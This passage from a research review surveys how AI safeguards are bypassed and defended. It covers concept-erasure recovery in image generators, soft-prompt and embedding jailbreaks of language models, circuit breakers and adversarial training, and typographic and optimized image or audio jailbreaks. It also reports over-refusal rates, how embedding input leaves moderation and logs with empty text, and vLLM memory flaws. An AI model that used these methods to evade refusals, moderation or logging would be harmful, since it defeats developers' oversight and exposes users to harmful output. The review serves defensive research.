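If a model draws a concept that was erased, the knowledge may have stayed in the model, or the test may have supplied it. Lu and colleagues distinguish between avoidance, where a model can still draw the concept but steers away from it, and destruction, where it has become much less able to draw it. Tests that supply little information about the concept are the most useful for telling avoidance and destruction apart.

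One test by Lu and colleagues adds extra noise after each denoising step so that the model explores more possible pictures. The test supplies no pictures or learned vectors. With a version of ESD that changes the layers outside cross-attention, recognition of the erased concept rose from 1.0% to 27.7%. Part of this rise may come from repetition, because they ran the test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. In another test, the original model performed the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. Concepts erased with UCE returned in 42.7% of cases, but the original model had already begun to draw them.

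Fine-tuning can restore concepts even more fully. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) briefly retrained erased models to draw ten objects again. For ESD, recognition rose from 0.48% to 76.68%, slightly above the original model's 74.88%. For UCE, it rose from 11.24% to 48.80% or 58.25%, depending on the training method. They timed retraining for one object at under seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant, but they did not measure how quickly a model with no prior knowledge of the objects would learn to draw them, so new learning could account for some of the recovery.

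Retraining on an unrelated subject avoids that problem. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from a model and then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog, as an ordinary user might. The share of gun prompts that succeeded rose from 2% to 24% when the erasure method was ESD, but only from 8% to 10% when it was UCE. The dog pictures contained no information about guns, so the model must have kept some after the erasure.

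Li and colleagues' own method erases a concept without altering the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. With this method, the rate rose from zero to 6% after the same fine-tuning. They acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

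An attacker who can write to a model's activations can also sometimes recover erased concepts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared activations in original and erased models, chose a few dozen features whose response to the concept had weakened, and added the original values back while the erased model was generating an image. They counted a concept as recovered if this worked clearly better than adding random features. Recovery succeeded for 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. These included 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

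The count of 40 is on the high side because it uses the better result from two versions of the test for each combination. For cats erased with UCE, the main experiment had a success rate of 76%, but in a new test with the procedure fixed in advance, only 7 of 48 pictures passed the detector. The added values also came from the original model and may have carried the concept. Shi and colleagues leave open how much knowledge remains after erasure.

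### Newer generators

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 read each prompt with two kinds of text encoder, CLIP and a language model called T5. These generators also lack the separate cross-attention layers that many older erasure methods edit. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that these methods therefore only partly remove concepts from Flux.

A method that changes only the CLIP encoder is easy to move between models. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes one that cut nudity generation on Flux by nearly half, while images matched harmless prompts as well as before. More than half of the nudity remained even without an attack. One likely reason is that the T5 encoder still passes on the full prompt.

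There is little evidence about attacks on these newer models. Shi and colleagues tried their activation test on a fast version of Flux from which a dog breed had been erased. The model produced the breed in 11 of 48 pictures, but it also did so in 8 with random features, so the test can't show whether the knowledge was still there.

### Erasure that does not depend on the prompt

If the weakness comes from training on a name, one remedy is to leave the name out. Pham and colleagues' 2024 paper does this with task vectors. They first fine-tune a model to draw the unwanted concept, using empty captions. The change in the weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta$, is the task vector, and subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights makes the model worse at drawing the concept:

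$$\theta_{\text{erased}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta).$$

Pham and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that draws digits and takes a prompt of only eight numbers, so that they could search the prompts systematically. With five possible values for each number, there are $5^8=390{,}625$ prompts. After conventional erasure of the digit 0, some of these still produced a zero with very high probability. With task vectors, the highest probability they found was lower at every level of detail they searched. Such a search is impossible for large models, so they instead found 100 varied embeddings that produced the concept in the original model and used them to choose how much of the task vector to subtract.

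Another remedy is to train against the attack. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent methods such as STEREO do this in two repeated stages. They search for inputs that bring the erased concept back, then train the model's weights to suppress what the search found.

Lu and colleagues' measurements show how well both remedies work and what they cost. The figures are the shares of pictures in which a classifier recognized the subject:

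| Method | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, by learned embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

A badly damaged model would also resist attack, because it could draw very little, but damage explains only part of STEREO's improvement over UCE. STEREO scored 22 percentage points lower than UCE on unrelated concepts, while its recovery rate for erased concepts was 65 points lower. It still fails to draw what users ask for nearly half the time, which few companies would accept.

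The resistance is also incomplete. When the original model performed the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, the concepts STEREO had erased returned in 21.2% of images. After task vectors had removed Van Gogh's style from a model, it could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night*.

Erasing a concept does the most damage to closely related ones. Erasing Barack Obama, for example, can spoil pictures of Will Smith. Chatthee and colleagues attribute this to the second stage of training, which often moves the concept's vectors further than necessary. Their method limits how far the vectors move and keeps them close to a general concept such as "person". It achieved a better balance than earlier methods for celebrities, styles and branded characters, but only matched the best of them for nudity. Using reference pictures can also make erasure less dependent on wording, but according to *Beyond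 Text Prompts* (2026), it may suppress harmless things with a similar shape or pose.

### Image checkers that users can leave out

Developers have also bundled open-weight generators with an image checker, a classifier that examines each finished picture and withholds it if it looks unsafe. The text encoder, the denoising network and the network that produces the pixels must all run to make a picture, but the checker runs after them and none of them uses its output. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can therefore leave the checker out without searching for an attack, training anything or losing picture quality. Pham and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a 2022 tutorial titled "How to remove the safety filter in 5 seconds".

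The same is true of negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and IRECE, which are all steps in the program that runs the model. Chatthee and colleagues left detachable modules out of their comparison for this reason. Erasure that changes the weights at least stays in the downloaded file, although someone can still defeat it by searching for an embedding or retraining the model.

A checker has an advantage over erasure on a hosted service, where users cannot remove it, because it examines the generated image. If a learned embedding or an inverted latent brings back a forbidden subject, the checker can still detect that subject, although it may fail to.

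A developer who releases weights can instead keep the unwanted pictures out of the training data. Pham and colleagues' experiments suggest that learned embeddings work much less well on a concept the model has never seen. But retraining is expensive, and data filters are unreliable. Researchers found many offensive pictures in LAION-400M, a widely used training set, even after standard filtering. Someone with the weights could also teach the model the missing concept. Unlearning in language models has the same problem.

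## Soft prompts and direct access to a language model's embeddings

Learned embeddings can make an image generator draw a subject its developer tried to erase, and can make a language model answer requests it would refuse if they came as text. In response, researchers have tried retraining models with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activations when it begins a harmful answer, and with continuous adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing when its input vectors shift.

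### The same goal over tokens and over vectors

An attacker starts with a harmful request $x$ and looks for something to add that makes the model likely to begin with a chosen reply $y$, usually an agreeable opening sentence. If the addition has to be text, the problem is

$$\min_{s\in V^k}\;-\log p\,\big(y\mid E(x),E(s)\big),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $k$ the number of added tokens and $E$ the look-up in the embedding table. If the addition can be a soft prompt, the problem is

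$$\min_{v\in\mathbb{R}^{k\times d}}\;-\log p\,\big(y\mid E(x),v\big),$$

where $v$ is any set of $k$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. Both searches minimize the same quantity, which is zero when the model is certain to reply with $y$. Only the permitted additions differ. The second problem also permits the embeddings of any text, so the best soft prompt is always at least as good as the best text of the same length.

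A soft prompt is also much easier to find than a text prompt, because gradient descent can adjust all of its numbers at once (40,960 of them for 20 vectors in Llama-3.2-1B). A text search can calculate the same gradient, but it has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient may not accurately predict the effect of such a large change. It therefore tests many candidates by running the model on each. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that one GCG text attack takes about 2,570 model evaluations. Their own search over vectors took ten gradient steps.

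### Soft prompts against refusals

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works on Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, all early open models with about seven billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and placed a few adjustable vectors after each harmful request. They did not alter the request's own vectors, because that risked fitting the answer's opening sentence too closely and spoiling the rest.

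Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answers throughout each search and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. By this count, the attack succeeded on every request for three of the models. For Vicuna, it succeeded on 99.4% of requests with a single added vector and 100% with more. When they counted only the first answer that began with the target sentence, the rate for Llama 2 was as low as 68.5%. The GCG paper had reported rates of 56.0% for Llama 2 and 99.0% for Vicuna with its text attack. The search over vectors needed only nine steps on average to get an agreeable opening, and Schwinn and colleagues estimate that it is about 10,000 times faster than comparable text attacks.

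One soft prompt can also work for many requests. Schwinn and colleagues trained a single set of vectors on half of their requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on nearly all of the unseen requests, again counting a success if any attempt during the search worked, so the vectors did not need to contain anything about a particular request. Vectors from the last step worked less well than earlier ones, which is a sign of overfitting. On Mistral, success with the shared vectors never exceeded 98.1%, because the same few requests failed each time.

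The researchers compared this attack with fine-tuning, the usual way to remove refusals from a downloaded model. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps succeeded 88.8% of the time. A soft prompt trained on 130 requests reached the same rate on unseen requests after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, using much less memory than fine-tuning. The soft prompt also needed no examples of harmful answers. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning set-up, so it does not show how high fine-tuning's success rate could be with better data or more steps.

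These success rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can overstate how much a model helped. Schwinn and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier, which rated the answers under attack as significantly more toxic for every model except Vicuna. These answers had lower perplexity than answers to plain requests, so the attack had not made the output incoherent. However, nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and fluent, offensive text may still be useless as instructions. The same method also recovered facts that had supposedly been removed from models (see the section on removing dangerous knowledge).

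Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues reported in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026) that even random noise in a prompt's embeddings could lead six open-weight models to give harmful answers.

### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly affects the start of an answer, so a soft prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing is often enough to bypass it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that also acts later in the answer. They reasoned that a model has to pass through similar internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the input was. If training disrupts those states, the defence should not depend on how the input arrives.

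The method uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. The original model serves as a fixed reference while a copy is trained. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the two models' activations at a chosen layer. On harmful answers, the training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}},h_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the copy's activations away from the original direction until the two are unrelated, and the copy should then produce nonsense or a refusal. On ordinary text, the training instead minimizes the distance

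$$\|h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{new}}\|,$$

which keeps the copy close to the original. All the weight is on the first goal at the beginning, and the two goals have equal weight by the end. For models that already refused well, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the answers, so that the model would process the harmful content without first preparing to refuse.

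They tested the method on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. These are some of the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimized embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
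| Altered activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

General ability hardly changed. On a ten-point test of conversation, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00. However, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also added circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes both images and text. To attack it, they optimized small changes to the pixels of images accompanying 133 harmful requests, then labelled the answers by hand. Circuit breakers reduced the share of requests the model complied with by 84%, and its scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within 0.5% of the original. This attacker had less freedom than one who can send embeddings directly, because the pixels could change only slightly and the vectors still had to come from the image encoder.

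### The re-evaluation of circuit breakers

The low rates for optimized embeddings surprised other researchers. In image recognition, attacks with no limit on the size of their changes should always succeed, so a defence that appears to stop them may only have been tested with a poor search. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the embedding test on the published models, but used a more stable method of taking gradient steps, started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated letter, and checked 20 answers per request as the search progressed.

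| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The jump to 100% comes partly from a more generous count and does not mean that most of the answers were harmful. But the count suits an attacker who runs a downloaded model and can easily make 20 attempts and keep the best answer. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers for each model and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers that the judge had marked as harmless, they found three harmful ones.

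The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the final rates are no evidence that the defence helped. In the middle row of the table, however, the improved search succeeded less often on the protected models than the original, weaker search had on the unprotected ones (92.1% and 80.4%). Circuit breakers may therefore make each attempt less likely to succeed, but that offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

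Zou and colleagues had already called optimized embeddings an unrealistically strong threat, and Schwinn and Geisler agree in the case of proprietary models, whose users normally can't send vectors. They consider the attack relevant mainly to open-weight models, and otherwise useful as a sanity check on a defence's claims. Their result does not overturn the low success rates for text attacks, although they mention early reports of handwritten prompts getting past circuit breakers. They did not repeat the image test, whose 84% reduction also depends on the quality of a gradient search and so needs the same scrutiny.

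### Training against vectors to resist text

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse despite them. This is slow with text attacks. In a comparison by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2, an earlier method based on GCG, took 1,568 seconds per weight update. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), took 3.2 seconds on the same hardware because it searches for embedding vectors instead of text. They estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as CAT over a whole training run.

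Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal. The program looks for the small shift in the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(y_h\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the shift in the vector of token $i$, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\epsilon$ caps the shift at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The program then adjusts the weights so that, at $E(x)+\delta^*$, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

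These shifts include none of the text attacks that the training is supposed to stop. GCG adds new tokens, while $\delta$ only moves vectors that are already there, and PAIR replaces the wording altogether. Any protection against text attacks must therefore come from generalization, and Xhonneux and colleagues found substantial generalization. On 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT, compared with 40% for R2D2. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (another automated text attack) all failed on every request against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, a variant that keeps the model close to its original behaviour without needing ordinary conversations. But with only 40 requests, an attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all of them about one time in 20.

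The shifted vectors seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave Gemma, a small model, the same training without them, it became no more robust. Across several versions of Gemma, resistance to shifted vectors during training also had a correlation of 0.99 with later resistance to GCG. This is plausibly because text attacks also reach the layers as vectors and work by pushing the model away from a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse under the worst small shifts may be harder to push in general.

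### A theory for a simplified model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first mathematical account of why this works. They study a simplified transformer that reads $N$ worked examples of a numerical problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an opponent shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. Afterwards, an attacker alters the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the model's expected error is then at most

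$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. Because $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, larger shifts during training lower the limit on the error. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and the other values stay fixed, raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17. This is how training in the embedding space can protect against changes made in the input space.

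The proof only bounds the error from above, so the actual error may not fall when the bound does. The final $O(1)$ term does not shrink with $\epsilon$. Fu and Wang replaced the actual training problem with one they could solve exactly, and their attacker makes small changes to numbers instead of swapping words. They argue that the simplified model is similar enough to a real one to be informative, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a chat model.

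The formula favours embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small, so the researchers added a term to CAT that makes the values more equal. Results on real models were mixed. The researchers measured the quality of ordinary answers by how often a judge model preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model. On Vicuna, the new term raised this rate from 36.66% to 65.13%, but attacks succeeded slightly more often than with plain CAT. On Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 45.71% to 29.74%.

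### What the robustness costs

Those figures also show how much damage plain CAT can do. Before adversarial training, the judge preferred Vicuna's answers 76.86% of the time. In the worst case, Mistral's rate fell from 90.96% to 15.76% while GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. Fu and Wang saw a much smaller loss on Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.14% to 77.07%. Xhonneux and colleagues reported modest losses, mostly on multiple-choice tests, but warned that such tests usually leave out the chat template and can miss a model's tendency to refuse in conversation. They also found that adversarially trained models are sensitive to phrasing. The R2D2 model refused a blunt request for a story but answered a politely worded dangerous request, and their own models showed a similar tendency.

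CAT leaves models vulnerable to many text attacks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, address this by rewording a harmful request more persuasively, then searching for a vector shift around the reworded version. They tested each model with plain requests and six text attacks, and counted a request as answered if any of the seven worked. To measure excessive refusals, they used 250 harmless questions that can look harmful, such as questions about killing a computer process.

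| Model | Measure | No extra training | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Harmful requests answered | 100% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 50.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful requests answered | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
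| Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful requests answered | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

The paper's summary gives a rate below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. That is roughly right, except on Llama 3, where MixAT scored 25.0% and one earlier method scored 40.0%. The larger problem is that, except on Zephyr, MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless questions, which a company running a general chat service could hardly accept. However, these questions are deliberately tricky, and the same models answered at least 85% of a simpler set.

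Training is fairly cheap. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr cost about $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. Adding some GCG strings to MixAT halved the attacks' success rate on Zephyr to 7.5% but raised the cost to about $80.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead give more weight to the training examples on which a model does worst. Adding this weighting to CAPO on Mistral cut the average attack success rate from 44.12% to 20.63%, with little effect on ordinary performance. One version, used with CAT on Llama 3, stopped every attack they tried, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing hard examples does not guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

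### Vectors without a size limit

A soft prompt differs from the attacks CAT trains against. CAT trains on vectors within a short distance of a request's own embeddings, while someone with the weights can add new vectors and move them any distance. The main results for CAT, MixAT and their successors come from text attacks, so they are evidence of protection for a service that accepts only text. Fu and Wang's theorem does not extend that evidence to soft prompts, because its bound on the error grows with $\rho^2$ and becomes infinite when the attacker's changes are unlimited.

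A model that resists text attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks on its embeddings. In Zou and colleagues' tests on a Mistral model trained with R2D2, the text attack GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, while optimized embeddings succeeded 46.3% of the time, even with a weak search method that Schwinn and Geisler later improved. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity result is another reason to doubt that training can close this gap, although it assumes more control over the input than a chat prompt allows.

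### Servers that accept embeddings

Soft prompts are also a concern for vLLM hosts that have enabled embedding input, which both of vLLM's main web interfaces can accept. In the chat interface, a client can put vectors into any message, including the one that contains the operator's standing instructions, and the server adds the chat template around them. In the older completions interface, the server adds no template, so the client has to include the standing instructions and role markers in the vectors, and an operator cannot count on its own instructions being there. A front end that deletes forged role markers from text would find none to delete in vectors sent to either interface.

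NVIDIA promotes the feature partly as a "secure alternative to traditional text prompts". A customer who sends embeddings leaves the text field empty. The server doesn't count tokens in embeddings, so it may report that the prompt contained zero tokens. A moderation model that reads the text field would receive an empty string, and so would a log that stores prompts for later review.

The privacy is limited because, in NVIDIA's example, the customer computes the vectors with the model's own embedding table. Anyone who has that table can find the row that matches each vector and read the text, and for an open-weight model the table is public. A host could therefore restore moderation by converting the vectors back to tokens, filtering the resulting text, and rejecting any vector that matches no row. In the terms used earlier, this would restrict a user from $X_3$ to $X_2$ and rule out soft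 prompts. It would also remove the privacy benefit and block customers who use specially trained embeddings, another use that NVIDIA advertises.

NVIDIA's design could also include a filter in the transform proxy, a separate program that can receive a customer's text and convert it before passing it on to the model server. The filter would check the text before the proxy converts it. This works only if customers have to send text, and NVIDIA's diagram shows the proxy also accepting ready-made embeddings.

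A host can also monitor the model's activations, which exist whatever form the input takes. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognize harmful content in the activations and stop the answer. The better of their two versions cut the success rate of optimized embeddings from 92.1% to 13.0% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 12.2% on Llama 3. But the attacker in this test did not know about the classifier and used the same search that had made circuit breakers look so strong. Moderating the model's answers also still works, because they are text.

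### Security flaws in the same feature

vLLM's advice to enable embedding input only for trusted users is about crashes, but malformed embeddings can do worse. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry from November 2025 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded embeddings that users had sent. A sender can save space by listing only the non-zero numbers in a grid, along with their positions. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to read such lists, had stopped checking the positions by default. A false position could make the server write outside the memory set aside for the grid, which could crash it or possibly let an attacker run code on it.

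OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker needs at least basic access to the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the vulnerable interface as open without a login to anyone who can reach it over the network, and gives this as one reason for treating the flaw as important.

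The flaw took several attempts to repair. NVD lists it as fixed in version 0.11.1, but that version only switched the feature off by default. In January 2026, a new advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), explained that the necessary check was still missing, so an attacker could still crash any server with the feature turned on. Another NVD entry, from June 2026, lists every version from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0 as affected.

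The check that vLLM eventually added was also flawed. According to *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, it relied on a setting shared by the whole program. When the server processed several sets of embeddings at once, one process could change the setting while another still needed it, letting a malformed grid through. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) gives the flaw a lower severity of 6.3 and lists it as present from a test release of version 0.20.2 until version 0.26.0.

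These are ordinary software flaws, separate from the gap in moderation. They let malformed data make the server misuse its memory, and programmers can fix them with a correct check. A soft prompt passes that check because it is well-formed data, with the right shape and valid positions, and the model then processes it as designed. Upgrading to version 0.26.0 therefore fixes the known memory flaws, but a text filter still can't read a soft prompt. Limiting the feature to trusted users can reduce both risks if the operator trusts those users not to request harmful content as well as not to attack the server.

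## Images and audio as inputs to language models

Few hosts let the public send raw embeddings, but many accept pictures and sound, which an encoder turns into embeddings. Someone who uploads a photo to a chat service therefore influences vectors that never pass through the tokenizer. An attacker can use this to get past a text safeguard in two ways. The picture or recording may contain a request that a person would understand but a text filter never reads. Or the attacker may adjust the pixels or the sound wave by gradient descent until they act on the model like a soft prompt, regardless of what a person sees or hears.

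### From pixels and sound to vectors

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images as input. In LLaVA, an early open example, an encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a projector converts these vectors to the length of the model's token embeddings, and the software inserts them into the input sequence at the image's position. An audio encoder can do the same with short stretches of a recording.

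*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA with two other designs. InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. IDEFICS keeps the picture out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers throughout the language model to look up information from the picture. All three designs add an image encoder to a language model already trained on text.

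Early fusion, used in Meta's Llama 4, combines text and pictures from the input stage, so the model learns shared representations for both. In an example from NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, the vector for the part of a street-sign photo that shows the word "STOP" ends up close to the vector for the token "STOP". The steps NVIDIA describes for Llama 4, in which picture vectors replace placeholders in the text, would fit LLaVA almost as well. Early fusion and adding an encoder to a language model differ mainly in when the model learns to use pictures. A language model with an added encoder may have finished its refusal training before it processed any pictures.

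With either design, a user who can upload pictures has all of $X_1$ plus the part of $X_3$ that the encoder can produce. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, estimated how much this adds for MiniGPT-4, an early open model that turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 vectors. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so the number of possible pictures is

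$$256^{3\times224\times224}\approx10^{362{,}507}.$$

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 32 tokens of text allow only $10^{128}$ combinations. Comparing this with the larger number of possible images exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because many images look alike and produce nearly the same vectors. Attackers benefit more from being able to adjust pixels directly with gradient descent.

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which users of a hosted service do not have. They can instead put readable content into a picture, which needs no gradient, or optimize a picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the hosted one.

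### Requests that a text filter never reads

In the simplest attack of this kind, called typographic, the attacker writes part of the request in a picture. FigStep, published by Gong and colleagues, puts an unfinished list in the picture and asks the model to complete it. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep on 315 harmful requests in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Across five open models, the average success rate rose from 40.57% for plain requests to 66.54% with FigStep. Success rose from 14.29% to 53.97% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell from 80.32% to 47.94% on a version of LLaVA.

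One possible reason for such a fall is that models understand a request less well when part of it is in a picture. *Text2VLM* (2025) measured understanding and refusal separately after moving key words from text prompts into pictures. Understanding dropped noticeably even on harmless tasks. When they understood a harmful request, all the models tested refused less often than they had in text.

More recent models often recognize a harmful request in a picture. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models pictures with a neutral instruction, so any harm came from the picture. The models refused between 61.7% and 100% of the time when the picture contained a written harmful request, and between 10.4% and 93.4% of the time when it showed a harmful subject without the written request. Refusal training therefore seems to work better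 on words in a picture than on what the picture shows. Unlike the model, a separate text filter receives only the neutral instruction, so it has no harmful content to detect.

NVIDIA's security testers went further and used pictures that contained no words. They showed models pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe, and the models wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". Similar picture puzzles made models issue commands to read or delete a file. The danger is greatest for agents, which can run the commands they write. NVIDIA showed that these attacks are possible but did not measure how often they work.

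The same words can be spoken with different tones, accents and emotions. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers use such features to get past safeguards designed around text. If a tone of voice makes the model less likely to refuse, a separate filter that reads the transcript can still catch the harmful words. The filter fails when the transcription program mistranscribes accented speech that the chat model interprets correctly, or when the tone changes the meaning of innocent words.

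### Optimized pictures and recordings

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) how much easier it is to optimize pixels than text. They first used two automated text attacks to try to make the language model Vicuna produce particular toxic phrases. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find short texts that made the older GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then tested whether the attacks could find such a text. The better attack solved only 11.1% of the problems, so its low success rate on Vicuna was weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

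Carlini and colleagues started from pictures of random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to make the model produce a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four model versions they tried, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. It counted as a success if the phrase merely appeared in the answer, and when an attacked model gave advice on a crime, the advice was poor. The researchers conjectured that a better search would also find text attacks, and the GCG attack confirmed this within weeks.

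Qi and colleagues wanted a single picture that would work for many requests. They collected 66 hateful sentences, $y_1,\dots,y_{66}$, and searched for the picture $x$ that made MiniGPT-4 most likely to produce them:

$$\min_x\;\sum_{i=1}^{66}-\log p(y_i\mid x).$$

They describe this as technically identical to training a soft prompt. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful instructions that had played no part in the search, sampled ten answers to each and read the answers themselves. For comparison, they ran a text search with the same goal and the same length of 32 tokens. These are the shares of answers that were harmful:

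| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Optimized picture | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The picture had been optimized only to produce hateful sentences, but it also made the model give more instructions for violent crimes. The text search used about 12 times as much computation and was less effective. MiniGPT-4 was poorly protected to begin with, as the first column shows, but the researchers also greatly increased toxic output from a version of LLaVA built on the more carefully trained Llama 2.

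The same method works on sound, because a recording is also a long list of numbers that can change in small steps. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, attackers have hidden harmful prompts in harmless recordings by making changes that people cannot hear, and this has worked against leading audio models. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tests recordings that carry an innocent spoken phrase. Automated judges rate the harm in the model's answers, and five listeners, who do not know which phrases to expect, each write down what they hear in 66 clips. If people hear only the innocent phrase, a transcript used for moderation will probably contain nothing else.

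### Whether optimized pictures transfer between models

An optimized picture threatens a hosted model only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on models other than the one it was made on. Qi and colleagues found some transfer when their best picture from MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. But toxic language is much easier to get from a model than useful help with a harmful task.

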